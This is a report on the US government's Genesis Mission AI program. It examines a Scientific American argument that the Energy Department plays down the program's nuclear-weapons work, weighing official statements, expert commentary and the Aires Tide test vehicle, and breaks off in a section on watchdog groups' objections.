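# The Genesis Mission's science message and its nuclear-weapons work

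## The Genesis Mission and the department that runs it

The Genesis Mission is a United States government program to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump launched it in November 2025, and the Department of Energy (DOE) runs it with other federal agencies, universities and companies. Most public descriptions of the program are about scientific discovery. In June 2026, the journalist Sarah Scoles argued in Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* that the program is more military than those descriptions suggest. Of the first 26 research challenges that DOE published, she counted seven on nuclear weapons and national security.

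DOE pays for particle accelerators and disease modeling and maintains the country's nuclear warheads. DOE and its predecessors have done both kinds of work since the 1940s, and that history is relevant to interpreting the challenges.

### How one department came to have both accelerators and warheads

Both lines of work go back to the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program in which the US Army and thousands of scientists built the first atomic bombs. According to a short history by the Department of Energy, the project employed 130,000 workers at its peak and had spent $2.2 billion by the end of the war. Its laboratories continued after the project ended, including Los Alamos in New Mexico, which began as "Project Y" (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026).

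After the war Congress debated whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic research, and chose civilians. In 1946 it gave the whole complex to the new Atomic Energy Commission, whose charter covered basic nuclear physics, energy, medicine and military uses. Only the federal government could build and run the large machines this work needed, so the commission put accelerators and other big instruments into a network of national laboratories. Scientists used them to discover new fundamental particles and to study nuclear reactions that the DOE Office of Science's *History* calls "critical to the design of advanced fission weapons". The commission did both kinds of research, with much the same equipment, for nearly thirty years.

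Congress abolished the commission in 1974, partly because it both developed and licensed nuclear power. Licensing went to a separate regulator. The laboratories and the weapons program passed to a short-lived successor agency and then, in 1977, to the new Department of Energy, where they joined energy programs from across the government. The law that created the department also put the weapons laboratories and the other multipurpose laboratories under separate management. The non-weapons laboratories went to an office for basic research, which has been called the Office of Science since 1998.

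The weapons side became a separate agency in 2000, when Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). AllGov's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, a profile on a website about federal agencies, traces the change to security failures at DOE involving foreign espionage. NNSA is a "semi-autonomous" part of DOE with its own administrator. It defines its job as the "military application of nuclear science", which covers warheads, work against proliferation and nuclear terrorism, emergency response, and reactors for Navy ships. NNSA (2024) put its workforce at more than 65,000, most of them contractor employees.

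DOE has 17 national laboratories, according to Power Magazine's *From the Manhattan Project to Fusion*. Three belong to NNSA: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, which has its main site in New Mexico. Most of the others belong to the Office of Science, including Argonne, Brookhaven, Fermilab, Lawrence Berkeley and Oak Ridge. NNSA's laboratories work closely with its factories. In November 2026 the Y-12 plant in Tennessee got permission to resume making an alloy for the cases that enclose essential components of a warhead. Experts from Livermore and Los Alamos had first evaluated the process and the finished metal, according to NNSA's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026).

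The weapons laboratories also do a good deal of civilian science. On its page about the Genesis challenges, the Department of Energy describes a Livermore project to design proteins that pick out rare earth elements, and Sandia software that predicts how electrons behave in materials. An NNSA laboratory's involvement in a Genesis project is therefore weak evidence that the project has anything to do with warheads, and one has to look at the project's purpose to tell.

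### Stockpile stewardship

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. Until then, weapons designers could check a component they doubted by exploding a device underground and measuring the result. The warheads have aged since then, and engineers have replaced parts in them, so the NNSA needs to assess whether they would still work and are still safe. Its program for doing this without a nuclear explosion is called stockpile stewardship.

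Scientists in the program combine records of past tests with new experiments that each reproduce part of what happens in a weapon. At Los Alamos, giant x-ray machines make high-speed films of mock weapon materials as they implode. At Livermore, the lasers of the National Ignition Facility squeeze fusion fuel to extreme temperatures and pressures. Heinrichs, Creedon and Remler, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, explain that data from fusion experiments feed into weapons simulations and support the design and certification of warheads.

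No experiment of this kind shows the whole weapon at work, so researchers must use computer simulation to combine the results. They write a program that models the physics, check it against the old tests and the new experiments, and use it to predict what a warhead with an aged or altered part would do. The calculations must follow metal, explosives and radiation through very fast changes in three dimensions, and researchers repeat them many times with slightly different assumptions. This is why the weapons laboratories became such large users of supercomputers. Livermore has El Capitan for its classified work and Tuolumne, a companion machine with the same components, for open science, including the protein project.

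The same history helps explain why the White House gave an AI research program to DOE. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a research scholar at the Institute for Law and AI who once worked at Livermore, told Scientific American that the department already had the right infrastructure from its weapons research and basic science.

Stewardship no longer describes everything NNSA is trying to do. In an interview for the trade-press report *Williams seeks to shake up NNSA's 'business as usual'* (Salem, 2026), the agency's administrator, Brandon Williams, called the scientific work of the decades after the Cold War essential but said it had come "at the expense of production". He said NNSA "has always been a production organization", and he wants to make it one again. The agency is now expanding its weapons work more than at any time since the end of the Cold War. An AI tool for NNSA could therefore help scientists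 understand an old warhead or help a plant make new parts faster, and the term "stewardship" comfortably covers only the first use.

### What the executive order requires

Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), on November 24, 2025. It opens with a "race for global technology dominance" in AI and compares the effort now needed to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The rest is mostly instructions to the secretary of energy, with deadlines.

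The order's largest instruction is to build the American Science and Security Platform, which this report calls the Genesis platform. It is meant to combine DOE's supercomputers and secure cloud computing with AI models, AI agents that can plan and run parts of an experiment, scientific datasets, and tools for automated experiments and manufacturing. The secretary had 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to try to demonstrate a first working version on at least one research problem.

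Those problems are the "national science and technology challenges". The secretary had 60 days to send the White House a list of at least 20 in priority fields. Trump named six fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors. The president's science adviser was then to work with other agencies on an expanded list, and the secretary must review the challenges every year. None of the six is a weapons field, but DOE had room to add others because the order introduces the six with the word "including" and also refers to an earlier White House memorandum on research priorities. The order's wording neither required weapons challenges nor ruled them out.

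The order uses the phrase "national security" three times. The program's stated aims include strengthening national security, along with faster discovery, energy dominance, a more productive workforce and a better return on public research money. The resources Genesis is to bring together include "national security sites" and "production plants". The secretary must also protect the platform in a way that fits its "national security and competitiveness mission", which includes following the rules on classified information. The order does not mention warheads, the stockpile or NNSA. Someone who knew DOE could have guessed that "production plants" meant places like Y-12, but a member of the public would have been unlikely to. The order therefore gives some support to each side. It stated the security purpose from the first day, so nobody can fairly say that the government hid it, but it did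 not indicate how much of the work would concern nuclear weapons.

The best-known goal of Genesis, to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, is not in the order. The day after the signing, McKenzie (2025), a reporter for the American Institute of Physics, traced the goal to a DOE press release. The order contains only a looser promise to "multiply the return on taxpayer investment into research and development". It requires a yearly report to the president on results, including publications, prototypes and "measurable scientific advances", but has no baseline for measuring a doubling. DOE has kept the goal and repeated it on the program's first anniversary in *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2026).

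DOE has also been more specific than the order about defense. It sorts the program's work under energy, discovery science and national security. In April 2026, two months before Scoles's article, its *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* (2026) described the security work as including the safety and reliability of the nuclear stockpile. It listed the doubling goal under discovery science.

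### Who is in charge

The order makes the secretary of energy, Chris Wright, responsible for carrying out the mission within DOE, while the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. The White House has since described the program as "led by the White House" in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), whereas DOE wrote in its anniversary fact sheet that it leads Genesis in coordination with Kratsios.

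Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, directs the mission day to day. He was still in the post in November 2026, when Zhang (2026) interviewed him about the first year for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The weapons laboratories answer to a different under secretary, Williams, who heads NNSA and is DOE's under secretary for nuclear security. Both sides of the department work on the challenges. In its April fact sheet, the Department of Energy described joint teams from its own offices and NNSA, with shared governance and common standards.

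The Department of Energy now calls AI "Super Intelligence (SI)" in its documents. In September 2026, its front page for the program, *The Genesis Mission* (2025), still had a sentence about harnessing "AI" for energy, science and national security. In the current version, the department has replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence (SI)" and left the rest of the sentence unchanged.

### Timeline

- November 24, 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14363.
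- February 12, 2026: DOE publishes the first 26 challenges, the February list, with a release that gives nine of them as examples, Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026).
- March 17, 2026: DOE invites laboratories, universities and companies to compete for $293 million. The terms of this Request for Applications (RFA) are in Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026).
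- June 2026: Scientific American publishes Scoles's article.
- July 22, 2026: DOE names the first 278 winning projects in Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The White House announces an expanded set of challenges with contributions from more than 15 agencies. The full July list, with 33 challenges, is online by the end of the month.
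- October 8, 2026: DOE adds 18 awards and gives the first-year total as 297 projects, in Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).
- November 24, 2026: Genesis is one year old. DOE now counts 20 participating federal agencies.

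## What Scientific American argued

Scientific American published Scoles's article, which is roughly a thousand words long, online on June 16, 2026, and in print in the July/August issue. Scoles is a contributing editor at the magazine and the author of *Countdown* (2024), a book about nuclear weapons. She drew on DOE's outlines of the 26 challenges on the February list and quoted two outside experts, Sokhansanj and Herbert Lin of Stanford University, who studies national security and new technologies. The print issue (volume 335, issue 1) is largely about American science under strain, with features on the federal funding system and the mood in laboratories.

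### The case for a mismatch

Scoles wrote that most public descriptions of Genesis emphasize science. She gave no examples, but there are several from the launch. The White House press release, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), opens with scientific breakthroughs and names the Apollo program as the inspiration, though the White House's executive order of the same day compared Genesis to the Manhattan Project. Like the press release, Kratsios cited Apollo when he spoke to reporters. Scientific American reported at the time that he promised AI would speed up work on "everything from protein folding to fusion plasma dynamics". The Department of Energy's website describes Genesis as an initiative to build "the world's most powerful scientific platform".

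Scoles compared this publicity with the February list, where she counted seven challenges, or 27 percent of the total, that "focus on nuclear weapons and national security". Someone who had heard only about Apollo and protein folding would hardly have expected so many. The list is her best evidence because DOE wrote it, but DOE also published it, so she cannot accuse the department of concealing its weapons challenges. Her complaint is about emphasis, and the list supports it.

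She then extended the argument to the other 19 challenges. Sokhansanj told her that these are closer to national security than they first appear, for several reasons. The United States wants to "win" at AI and to depend less on other countries for critical minerals and manufactured goods. Leadership in science has also given the country influence abroad since the Second World War, and in DOE's fields that influence often has a military side. Finally, much of the research is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. For instance, a particle accelerator built for physics can also help show how particles behave inside a weapon.

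Dual use is the strongest of these reasons because one can check it for a particular machine or project. Influence abroad is much weaker evidence about Genesis, since a space telescope or a cancer trial also adds to a country's scientific standing. By that test, nearly all federal research would count as security work, and Genesis would not be unusual. The argument therefore depends mostly on the seven challenges.

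### The headline and the article under it

The online headline is "Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons", and the print title was "Let There Be Weapons". In the subheading, the magazine contrasted DOE's talk of scientific discovery with the first challenges, which "tell a different story". The illustration shows a DOE folder stamped "Classified", with weapons drawings slipping into the files. Someone who saw only these could easily conclude that weapons were the real purpose of Genesis and science was the cover story, but Scoles did not write that anywhere in the article.

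Scoles's own account of the seven challenges is more mixed. Three involve finding, tracing or responding to nuclear threats from others, and this report calls them threat-detection challenges. In one, AI would combine sensor readings, simulations and intelligence to detect a nuclear or radiological attack. In another, it would help analysts trace radioactive material to its source, and in the third it would look for signs that such material was moving where it should not. Scoles described this work as "protecting people from nuclear threats".

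The other four concern the US arsenal. This report calls them weapons-production challenges, though they also cover design and testing. AI would search DOE's archive of old experiments and weapons tests, some of it still on paper or film. It would also help schedule and steer new experiments, such as those at Los Alamos that film imploding materials with x-rays, help with safety planning at hazardous plants, and speed up the handoff from weapons designers to manufacturers. If "work on nuclear weapons" means work on American warheads, the headline fits these four challenges, or 15 percent of the list.

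Scoles also addressed two fears that the headline might raise, writing that nobody is proposing to let AI decide on a nuclear launch and that the new data for Genesis will not come from nuclear test explosions, "at least for now".

She was more uneasy about production. She quoted DOE's outlines on "streamlining production" and "removing red tape" at high-hazard facilities, and added in parentheses that this did not mean the red tape that exists for good reason. It is hard to tell whether she was passing on an assurance or being ironic. She wrote that the plans as a whole fall "somewhere between bad grammar and the launch codes", which is true but would also be true of almost anything a nuclear-weapons agency might do with AI. She placed the handoff from design to production nearer the frightening end of that range than the rest. She did not explain why, but it is the challenge most directly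 concerned with producing modernized weapons sooner.

### Lin on AI in weapons work

Lin told Scientific American that when people hear "AI plus nukes", they immediately think of a machine that starts a war. He ranks the possible uses from stupid to benign. Giving AI control of launches is at the stupid end, and he said nobody in the military or the National Security Council wants it. Using AI to check the grammar of a memo on nuclear policy is at the benign end. He sees AI in weapons work as one more step in a long history of computing. "AI is just another way of doing computers," he said, and since computers can be applied to everything, AI "can be applied to everything in weapons".

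This makes Scoles's finding less surprising. Weapons scientists have relied on supercomputers for decades, so an AI program at DOE was always likely to reach them. But Lin's remark does not address the complaint about publicity. If anything, it strengthens the case for telling the public about the weapons work early, because DOE could have foreseen it.

Lin (2025) had set out his view at greater length a year earlier in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. He placed the cases that need thought between the absurd uses and the uncontroversial ones: predicting which parts of a weapon or missile are about to fail, planning a cruise missile's flight path, combining sensor data that might signal an attack, and suggesting options to commanders. He wrote before Genesis existed, and his main subject was command and control, the chain of people and machines that carries a national leader's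 order to the forces that would launch the weapons. Much of the weapons work in Genesis happens in laboratories and factories, long before any such order.

The longer article also qualifies the phrase "just another way of doing computers". With ordinary software, a programmer can at least in principle follow the steps from input to output. A machine-learning system stores what it has learned as a vast number of numerical values, which people generally cannot turn into rules they understand. This makes it hard to know why the system gave a particular answer, so users have to judge the system by checking its answers against something they already know.

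Lin listed that check as one of six conditions that make a use of AI in nuclear work less risky. The others are that mistakes have minor consequences, that companies already do something similar, that people have time to review the output, that the rest of the system can run without the AI, and that someone can contain the damage if the AI fails. He argued that a project makes more sense the more of these conditions it meets.

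Lin did not apply these conditions to Genesis, but they suggest that detecting an attack, one of the challenges Scoles described as protective, may be a riskier place to trust AI than some of the work on warheads. Searching the archive of old weapons data fits most of the conditions. A scientist who gets a surprising result can check the original record, there is no hurry, and the archive is still there if the software fails. Safety planning at a plant also leaves time for review, though a mistake there could injure workers. Detecting an attack fits the conditions least, because the stakes are enormous, officials may have little time, and there may be no way to confirm the answer before they must act.

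Lin gave a similar warning in the article. Many people think of AI as "an oracle that can tell you truth", he said, "and it can't". Scoles reported that he was thinking particularly of judgments about actual or possible attacks. In 2025 he had given the example of a false alarm in November 1979, when a training tape got into an operational US warning computer. Lin argued that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real, because a realistic exercise contains exactly the data one would expect from an attack. To recognize the error, someone had to look beyond the sensors. Lin's example involved missile warning, while the Genesis challenge also covers radiological attacks, which might not involve a missile. But the same difficulty arises wherever the AI has no information from outside its own data.

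Keeping a person in charge does not fully solve this. Lin pointed out that a leader may formally make the decision but have no information except the AI's output. People also tend to defer too readily to computers, which researchers call automation bias. Lin prefers the phrase "meaningful human control" to the more common "human in the loop" because it makes people ask what the human is able to do.

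### Sokhansanj on DOE and dangerous science

Between working at Livermore and working on AI policy, Sokhansanj taught biomedical engineering and then became a lawyer, according to *Bahrad Sokhansanj*, his staff profile at the Institute for Law and AI. In Scoles's article, he broadly approved of the choice of DOE to host Genesis. He said DOE could use Genesis to direct its laboratories and computers toward a single strategic objective, whereas such resources had until now been scattered across the government.

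He had made a similar argument soon after the launch. In *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) called the program a "bold plan" that suits DOE's strengths and could help the government learn how to oversee AI-driven science. But they cautioned that a president cannot create new funding or legal authority by executive order, so the full platform would depend on Congress, other agencies and private partners.

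He worries that if Genesis succeeds in speeding up science, it will also produce dangerous results faster. He gave Scientific American the example of synthetic biology research that amounts to a roadmap for a biological weapon. He proposed that DOE spend some of the program's resources on countermeasures against such dangers, and on cybersecurity to stop hackers from stealing the program's secrets and discoveries.

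The accelerator helps Scoles's case because the concern there is that a civilian project also serves the government's own weapons program. Synthetic biology raises a different dual-use concern, that a terrorist or a hostile state might misuse a discovery made for medicine. That danger would exist even if DOE had no warheads, so it is a reason to guard the research but little evidence of whether Genesis is a military program.

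Sokhansanj and Arnold argued that the existing safeguards might not be enough. In May 2025, six months before Genesis, Trump had ordered a revision of the rules for risky biological research, including a replacement for a withdrawn policy on dual-use work and enhanced pathogens. Several revisions were still unfinished in December. Federal rules also apply most clearly to federally funded research. It was less clear how they would apply to a private scientist who took an AI model or dataset from Genesis and did the laboratory work independently. Sokhansanj and Arnold hoped Genesis would prompt the government to finish the new rules.

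Scientific American also raised a question similar to Scoles's, because the order didn't specify who could use the Genesis platform or whether it would serve science broadly or only "national security-priority domains". The magazine expected access to begin with federal researchers and a small group of partners. DOE has since opened its funding competition to universities and companies, but a grant is not the same as access to the whole platform. Who gets that access would be better evidence of the balance between science and security than any press release.

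Neither expert accused the government of deceiving anyone. Lin's quoted remarks are about what AI can and cannot do in nuclear work, not how DOE has advertised the program. Sokhansanj said the challenges have more to do with security than they seem to, which somewhat supports Scoles, but he treated this as normal for DOE. The contrast between the publicity and the list is Scoles's own observation. It holds up reasonably well without the experts' support, since anyone can compare the two, but it would be wrong to cite either man as saying that Genesis is a weapons program in disguise.

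### The department's silence

Scientific American reported that Livermore, Los Alamos and DOE headquarters did not respond to requests for comment. Scoles did not mention asking Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, or any of the civilian laboratories. The article therefore has no explanation from DOE of why the department describes Genesis as it does. Press offices ignore reporters for many reasons, so their silence is not evidence that Scoles was right.

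DOE does not appear to have replied since, and no follow-up coverage discussing her argument has turned up. The magazine publishes readers' letters several months after an issue. Shattuck's *Readers respond to the May 2026 issue* appeared in mid-September, so any letters on the July/August issue would have been due late in the year. It is unclear whether any concerned Genesis.

Officials have said a good deal about the program since June, but none of it is clearly a response to Scoles. In his November interview with Zhang, Gil defended Genesis against a separate complaint, disputing reports that his office had diverted research money to it. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), which announced the first awards, came out five weeks after Scoles's article. Its full headline ends with "AI-Driven Scientific Discovery",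 and its summary lists national security third, after energy and discovery science.

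## How Energy Department officials describe the defense work

DOE officials explained the purpose of Genesis many times before Scoles's article appeared and have continued to do so since. Their statements contain a fair defense of the department, but some offices tell the public much more about weapons than others.

### Three aims from the first day

The Department of Energy's best argument is that it named national security as a purpose of Genesis on the day the program began. Its release, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), set out "three key challenges": energy dominance, discovery science and national security. Under national security, the department promised systems to "ensure the safety and reliability of the U.S. nuclear stockpile" and faster development of "defense-ready materials". These statements were in the main text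 of a short release, so any reporter who read it all would have known that Genesis included work on warheads.

Four days later, Gil (2025) told the staff of DOE and its laboratories in *Under Secretary Gil's Letter to the Community* that the challenges would "reflect the full scope of the missions of the Department", including national security. He called China the country's "most formidable competitor and adversary" and described science and technology as "the new currency of strategic power". He also wrote that the government had run the Manhattan Project alone and in secrecy, but that Genesis would need companies and universities. Gil was referring to partners, not promising openness. Companies now build AI supercomputers costing tens of billions of dollars, and he wanted Genesis to benefit from them.

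DOE also put the challenges online in full. The first 26 are in its *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* and the later 33 are in its *Genesis Mission*, though the preface to the later document gives the purpose simply as using AI "to transform scientific discovery". National security was also a topic at the program's Washington summit on July 22. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Summit Agenda* (2026) lists it as the subject of one of four three-minute talks within Gil's keynote. The others are on mathematics, imaging and the power grid.

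Scoles's complaint about emphasis could still be right despite this record, because an agency can disclose something on the first day and then rarely mention it again.

### The February press release

The February 12 press release is the best place to test her complaint, because in it DOE introduced the challenges to the public and chose nine of the 26 as examples. Eight are about the power grid, particle accelerators, new materials, underground energy resources, autonomous laboratories, manufacturing, quantum algorithms and microelectronics. Only the ninth, digitizing historic nuclear data, comes from NNSA's group of challenges. If DOE had picked its examples in proportion to Scoles's count, two or three would have been about nuclear weapons and national security.

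DOE also described the nuclear data in very general terms, writing of "eight decades of nuclear research" and a searchable database "to inform future energy and security decisions". The wording is accurate, but most people would probably think it refers to nuclear power rather than the old weapons tests that Scoles described.

The phrase "national security" appears four times in the main text, including in Gil's comment that AI is "a game-changer for science, energy, and national security". Apart from a line on microelectronics, DOE gave no example of what the phrase meant, and the word "weapon" does not appear. Kratsios spoke only of faster discovery and of breakthroughs that would "benefit the American people".

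DOE came closest to mentioning warheads in a statement from Williams, who said NNSA would use AI in work ranging "from modernizing our nuclear deterrent to safeguarding critical infrastructure". The statement comes at the very end, under "Additional quotes for media". That placement is weak evidence that DOE was trying to bury it, because the quote from Alex Fitzsimmons, the acting under secretary of energy, is in the same place, as was Gil's in the launch release. DOE's choice of examples is better evidence that it played down the weapons work, as is the absence of the stockpile from the main text, where DOE had put it in November.

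The release ends with a link to the full list, so a curious reader was one click away from the rest.

### The website and the awards

The Department of Energy begins its Genesis web page, in the version online in November 2026, with all three aims. A few lines down, it returns to one of them, describing "a national SI-for-science ecosystem", new partnerships and new capabilities, "All to accelerate scientific discovery."

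The Department of Energy features nine projects on a companion page about the challenges. Weapons laboratories lead three of them, but the department presents none as weapons work, which is mostly accurate. The doubtful case is URSA, Los Alamos software in which AI agents plan research, run calculations and propose hypotheses. The department says URSA has helped design capsules for inertial confinement fusion, the kind of fusion studied at the National Ignition Facility, but doesn't mention that such experiments also serve weapons research.

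The Department of Energy announced the first awards in July and gave nuclear energy, critical minerals, chip design and commercial fusion as examples. The largest award, $60 million over three years, is for delivering civilian nuclear facilities faster and running them more cheaply. In October the department wrote that Trump had launched Genesis to speed up discovery and strengthen American leadership "in science, medicine, and technology". The sentence no longer mentioned national security, but it no longer mentioned energy either, even though the new projects included fusion and geothermal power. Someone hiding weapons work would have had no reason to cut energy, so the omissions look more like loose writing.

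The awards also explain much of the announcement's wording. The 12 larger projects announced in October came through the Office of Science and cover subjects including fundamental particles, RNA and enzymes, so there was little reason for the release to discuss warheads. The sentence about Trump is misleading only because it gives the purpose of the whole program, not just these grants.

DOE's announcement of more than $800 million in support from partners, also made on July 22, is harder to excuse in this way. The Department of Energy (2026) called Genesis "the national AI-for-science effort" in the subheading. Further down, it counted "five NNSA plants and sites" among the members of the Genesis consortium but didn't mention that NNSA's plants make parts for warheads.

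Officials on the department's science side talk in much the same way. In March, Kristen Ellis, a senior official in Gil's office, told a nuclear-waste conference in Phoenix that Genesis would be "the most complex and powerful scientific instrument ever built", according to ExchangeMonitor's *Genesis Mission should produce advanced scientific platform, DOE exec says* (2026). At an Amazon Web Services event on June 29, Gil said he wanted to double the output of a "trillion-dollar-a-year R&D engine", in the wording of ExchangeMonitor's *DOE expects Genesis Mission to double R&D productivity over next decade* (2026). He called his plan to connect AI agents with supercomputers and future quantum computers "an internet of science", a phrase he used again in his November interview with Zhang.

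Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) reports that the results Gil considers most important include AI models that can help with national security and economic development, as well as with scientific work such as protein folding.

### NNSA's own account

NNSA has been much more direct. On December 1, 2025, a week after the executive order, it announced a request for information, a notice in which an agency asks outsiders for ideas before deciding what to buy. NNSA (2025) described its part in Genesis as including "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines" and improving nonproliferation work. It asked AI developers, cloud-computing companies, universities and think tanks about building and running AI on classified systems, preparing training data, improving models and forming partnerships. It hoped to develop "self-improving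 AI models for advanced physics and engineering".

Williams said that Genesis "provides a clear mandate". NNSA evidently had no doubt that Trump's order covered warheads, though the order does not name them, and said so ten weeks before DOE published the February list. Scoles's count would have been little surprise to anyone who followed the agency's news.

Gil and Williams appeared together at Los Alamos on February 11, the day before DOE's press release. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026), they discussed Genesis, AI, quantum computing, weapons modernization and the production of pits, the plutonium cores of warheads. Williams told employees that NNSA makes "weapons that deter our enemies". Gil described a set of "lighthouse challenges" in national security, science and energy, in that order. He had discussed the same challenges five days earlier at Brookhaven, a civilian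 laboratory. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he stressed data and computing power there. Two talks are too few to show that he changes his message to suit the laboratory.

The Los Alamos visit also included the stamping of a finished pit as ready for the stockpile. The laboratory's account, published on February 12, mentioned Genesis alongside plutonium pits, while another government web page that day mentioned it alongside particle accelerators and the power grid. The Los Alamos page shows that the laboratory saw no need to keep the two subjects apart, but not that Genesis will help to make pits.

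Williams said at Amazon Web Services' summit in Washington on June 30, a day after Gil's "internet of science" remarks, that Gil was working to bring industry into the program, while his own job was "to run the dark side of that" (FedScoop, *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, 2026). He was probably joking, and he went on to talk about protecting NNSA's assets and keeping pace with industry, but Genesis does have a classified side. The same day, NNSA announced its first agency-wide authorization of a cloud system for Restricted Data, the legal category that covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons. The agency will use the system for Genesis, among other things.

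Gil is also evidently willing to discuss NNSA's role, at least with readers who already know what the agency does. According to ExchangeMonitor's *Gil* (2026), a July report in a subscription newsletter on nuclear security and deterrence, he said NNSA would combine shared AI infrastructure with research challenges specific to its mission.

### Aires Tide

On June 24, 2026, eight days after Scoles's article went online, NNSA (2026) announced an experimental flight-test vehicle called Aires Tide. The agency called it "the first tangible demonstration" of the Genesis platform. The three weapons laboratories developed the vehicle with NNSA's Kansas City National Security Campus, a factory that makes non-nuclear parts for weapons.

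Aires Tide, which is not itself a weapon, carries sensors to measure the heat and vibration that a nuclear weapon would undergo on its way to a target, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*. Engineers need these measurements to know what a warhead's parts must withstand.

The designers used AI tools to work out the vehicle's internal shape and structure, including where to put sensors and the electrical connections that distribute power, and to help improve its resistance to heat and stress. They then made the body from Inconel, a heat-resistant alloy of nickel, chromium and iron, on a 3D printer that melts metal powder with a laser, layer by layer. The printer made the 11-foot-tall cone as seven nested pieces, all at the same time, and the team then separated and assembled them. Printing took less than six days. The team had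 printed an earlier prototype from carbon-fiber composite in January, along with several smaller versions.

The Aires Tide flights were more modest than the announcement might suggest. NNSA reported that scientists completed two successful tests in May, dropping the vehicle from 32,000 feet over the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Sandia described a May 19 drop of a half-scale version from a balloon. Neither reported a flight of the full-size metal cone. A fall from a balloon is also far gentler than a warhead's return from space at many times the speed of sound. The tests produced useful data on the design but could not show that Aires Tide would survive the conditions it is supposed to measure.

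NNSA claims that the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing. Sandia gave the same figure for cost, but its timeline works out to roughly five times faster. Researchers designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, and Sandia put the usual time at about two years. The agency and the lab may have measured different things, but neither explained its comparison or gave a cost in dollars. It is unclear how much of the saving came from AI. Sandia wrote that printing the pieces together, instead of one by one, significantly reduced both time and cost.

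Aires Tide is less closely tied to Genesis than NNSA's description implies, and the researchers might well have built it without Genesis. Work began in October, at least three weeks before Trump signed the order, and the vehicle flew about three months before DOE's deadline for showing a first working version of the platform. The team used two supercomputers the laboratories already had, Venado and El Capitan. In their announcements, neither NNSA nor Sandia identified a model, dataset or tool that the researchers could not have had without Genesis.

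The project is therefore poor evidence that DOE built the platform for weapons first. But NNSA chose a weapons-testing vehicle as the program's first achievement, which is good evidence of how the agency sees Genesis. Sandia described a future in which engineers could create "new weapons systems at far less time and expense", which goes well beyond maintaining old warheads. It added that Aires Tide itself was a concept demonstrator and not for production.

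NNSA's announcement of Aires Tide was less blunt than its request for information. It refers several times to "national security solutions" and the like but never uses the word "weapon", so readers needed Sandia's account to learn what the vehicle was for. NNSA did display the full-size cone publicly, on the National Mall in Washington starting June 25, as part of a fair for the country's 250th anniversary. A month later, neither the White House's release for the Genesis summit nor DOE's two releases that day mentioned Aires Tide.

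### Concealment or emphasis

The White House nevertheless disclosed more about weapons in its release than DOE had in February. It described 18 of the expanded program's challenges, three of which involve NNSA. One, which NNSA shares with the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), would speed up "the design, testing, and certification of conventional and nuclear weapon components". The other two concern new materials for the nuclear-weapons complex and methods for tracing nuclear material and the debris of a detonation. Readers could learn from this page alone that Genesis includes designing nuclear-weapon parts.

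Science still dominates the presentation. The White House said the challenges covered "health care, energy, infrastructure, manufacturing, and affordability". It listed the weapons-design challenge under "Building American Industrial Strength", next to microelectronics and industrial biology. It quoted 12 officials, none from NNSA. Kratsios said the aim was to "harness AI for scientific discovery". Only Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, spoke of supporting "the American warfighter".

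DOE has not hidden the defense work, but it plays that work down in its general publicity. The evidence is mixed on whether officials tell the weapons community one thing and the public another. Gil's most specific remarks on NNSA did reach a specialist readership, but NNSA published its request for information on the same public website as DOE's science announcements, and tourists could walk up to Aires Tide. Nothing in the statements suggests that anyone planned the difference. A more ordinary explanation is that each office promotes its own work. Gil's office pays for science and writes about it, while NNSA writes about deterrence.

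Someone who read only DOE's general announcements, for which its headquarters is responsible, would still learn too little about the weapons work. Headquarters could have addressed most of Scoles's complaint in advance by including one or two of the weapons challenges among its nine examples in February, as the White House did in its own list five months later.

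## What arms-control and watchdog groups object to

Tri-Valley CAREs, which monitors the Livermore laboratory on behalf of people who live nearby, has written more fully about Genesis than any other watchdog group. It worries that AI will speed up weapons work while the people who check that work get no more time, information or authority. The group is hardly concerned with how DOE advertises Genesis. It even writes that the government presents Genesis as a way to speed up "national security work", which is almost the opposite of what Scoles found.

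The Alliance for Nuclear Accountability, a national network, published the same article, *Project Genesis at LLNL*, so the two groups are making a single objection.

### The case about Livermore

Tri-Valley CAREs argues that the public should watch Genesis closely at Livermore because the laboratory has classified weapons data, supercomputers, high-explosives research and fusion experiments in one place. The group calculates that nuclear weapons activities make up roughly 89 percent of the laboratory's fiscal 2027 budget request, and concludes that most of the laboratory's AI work must also concern weapons.

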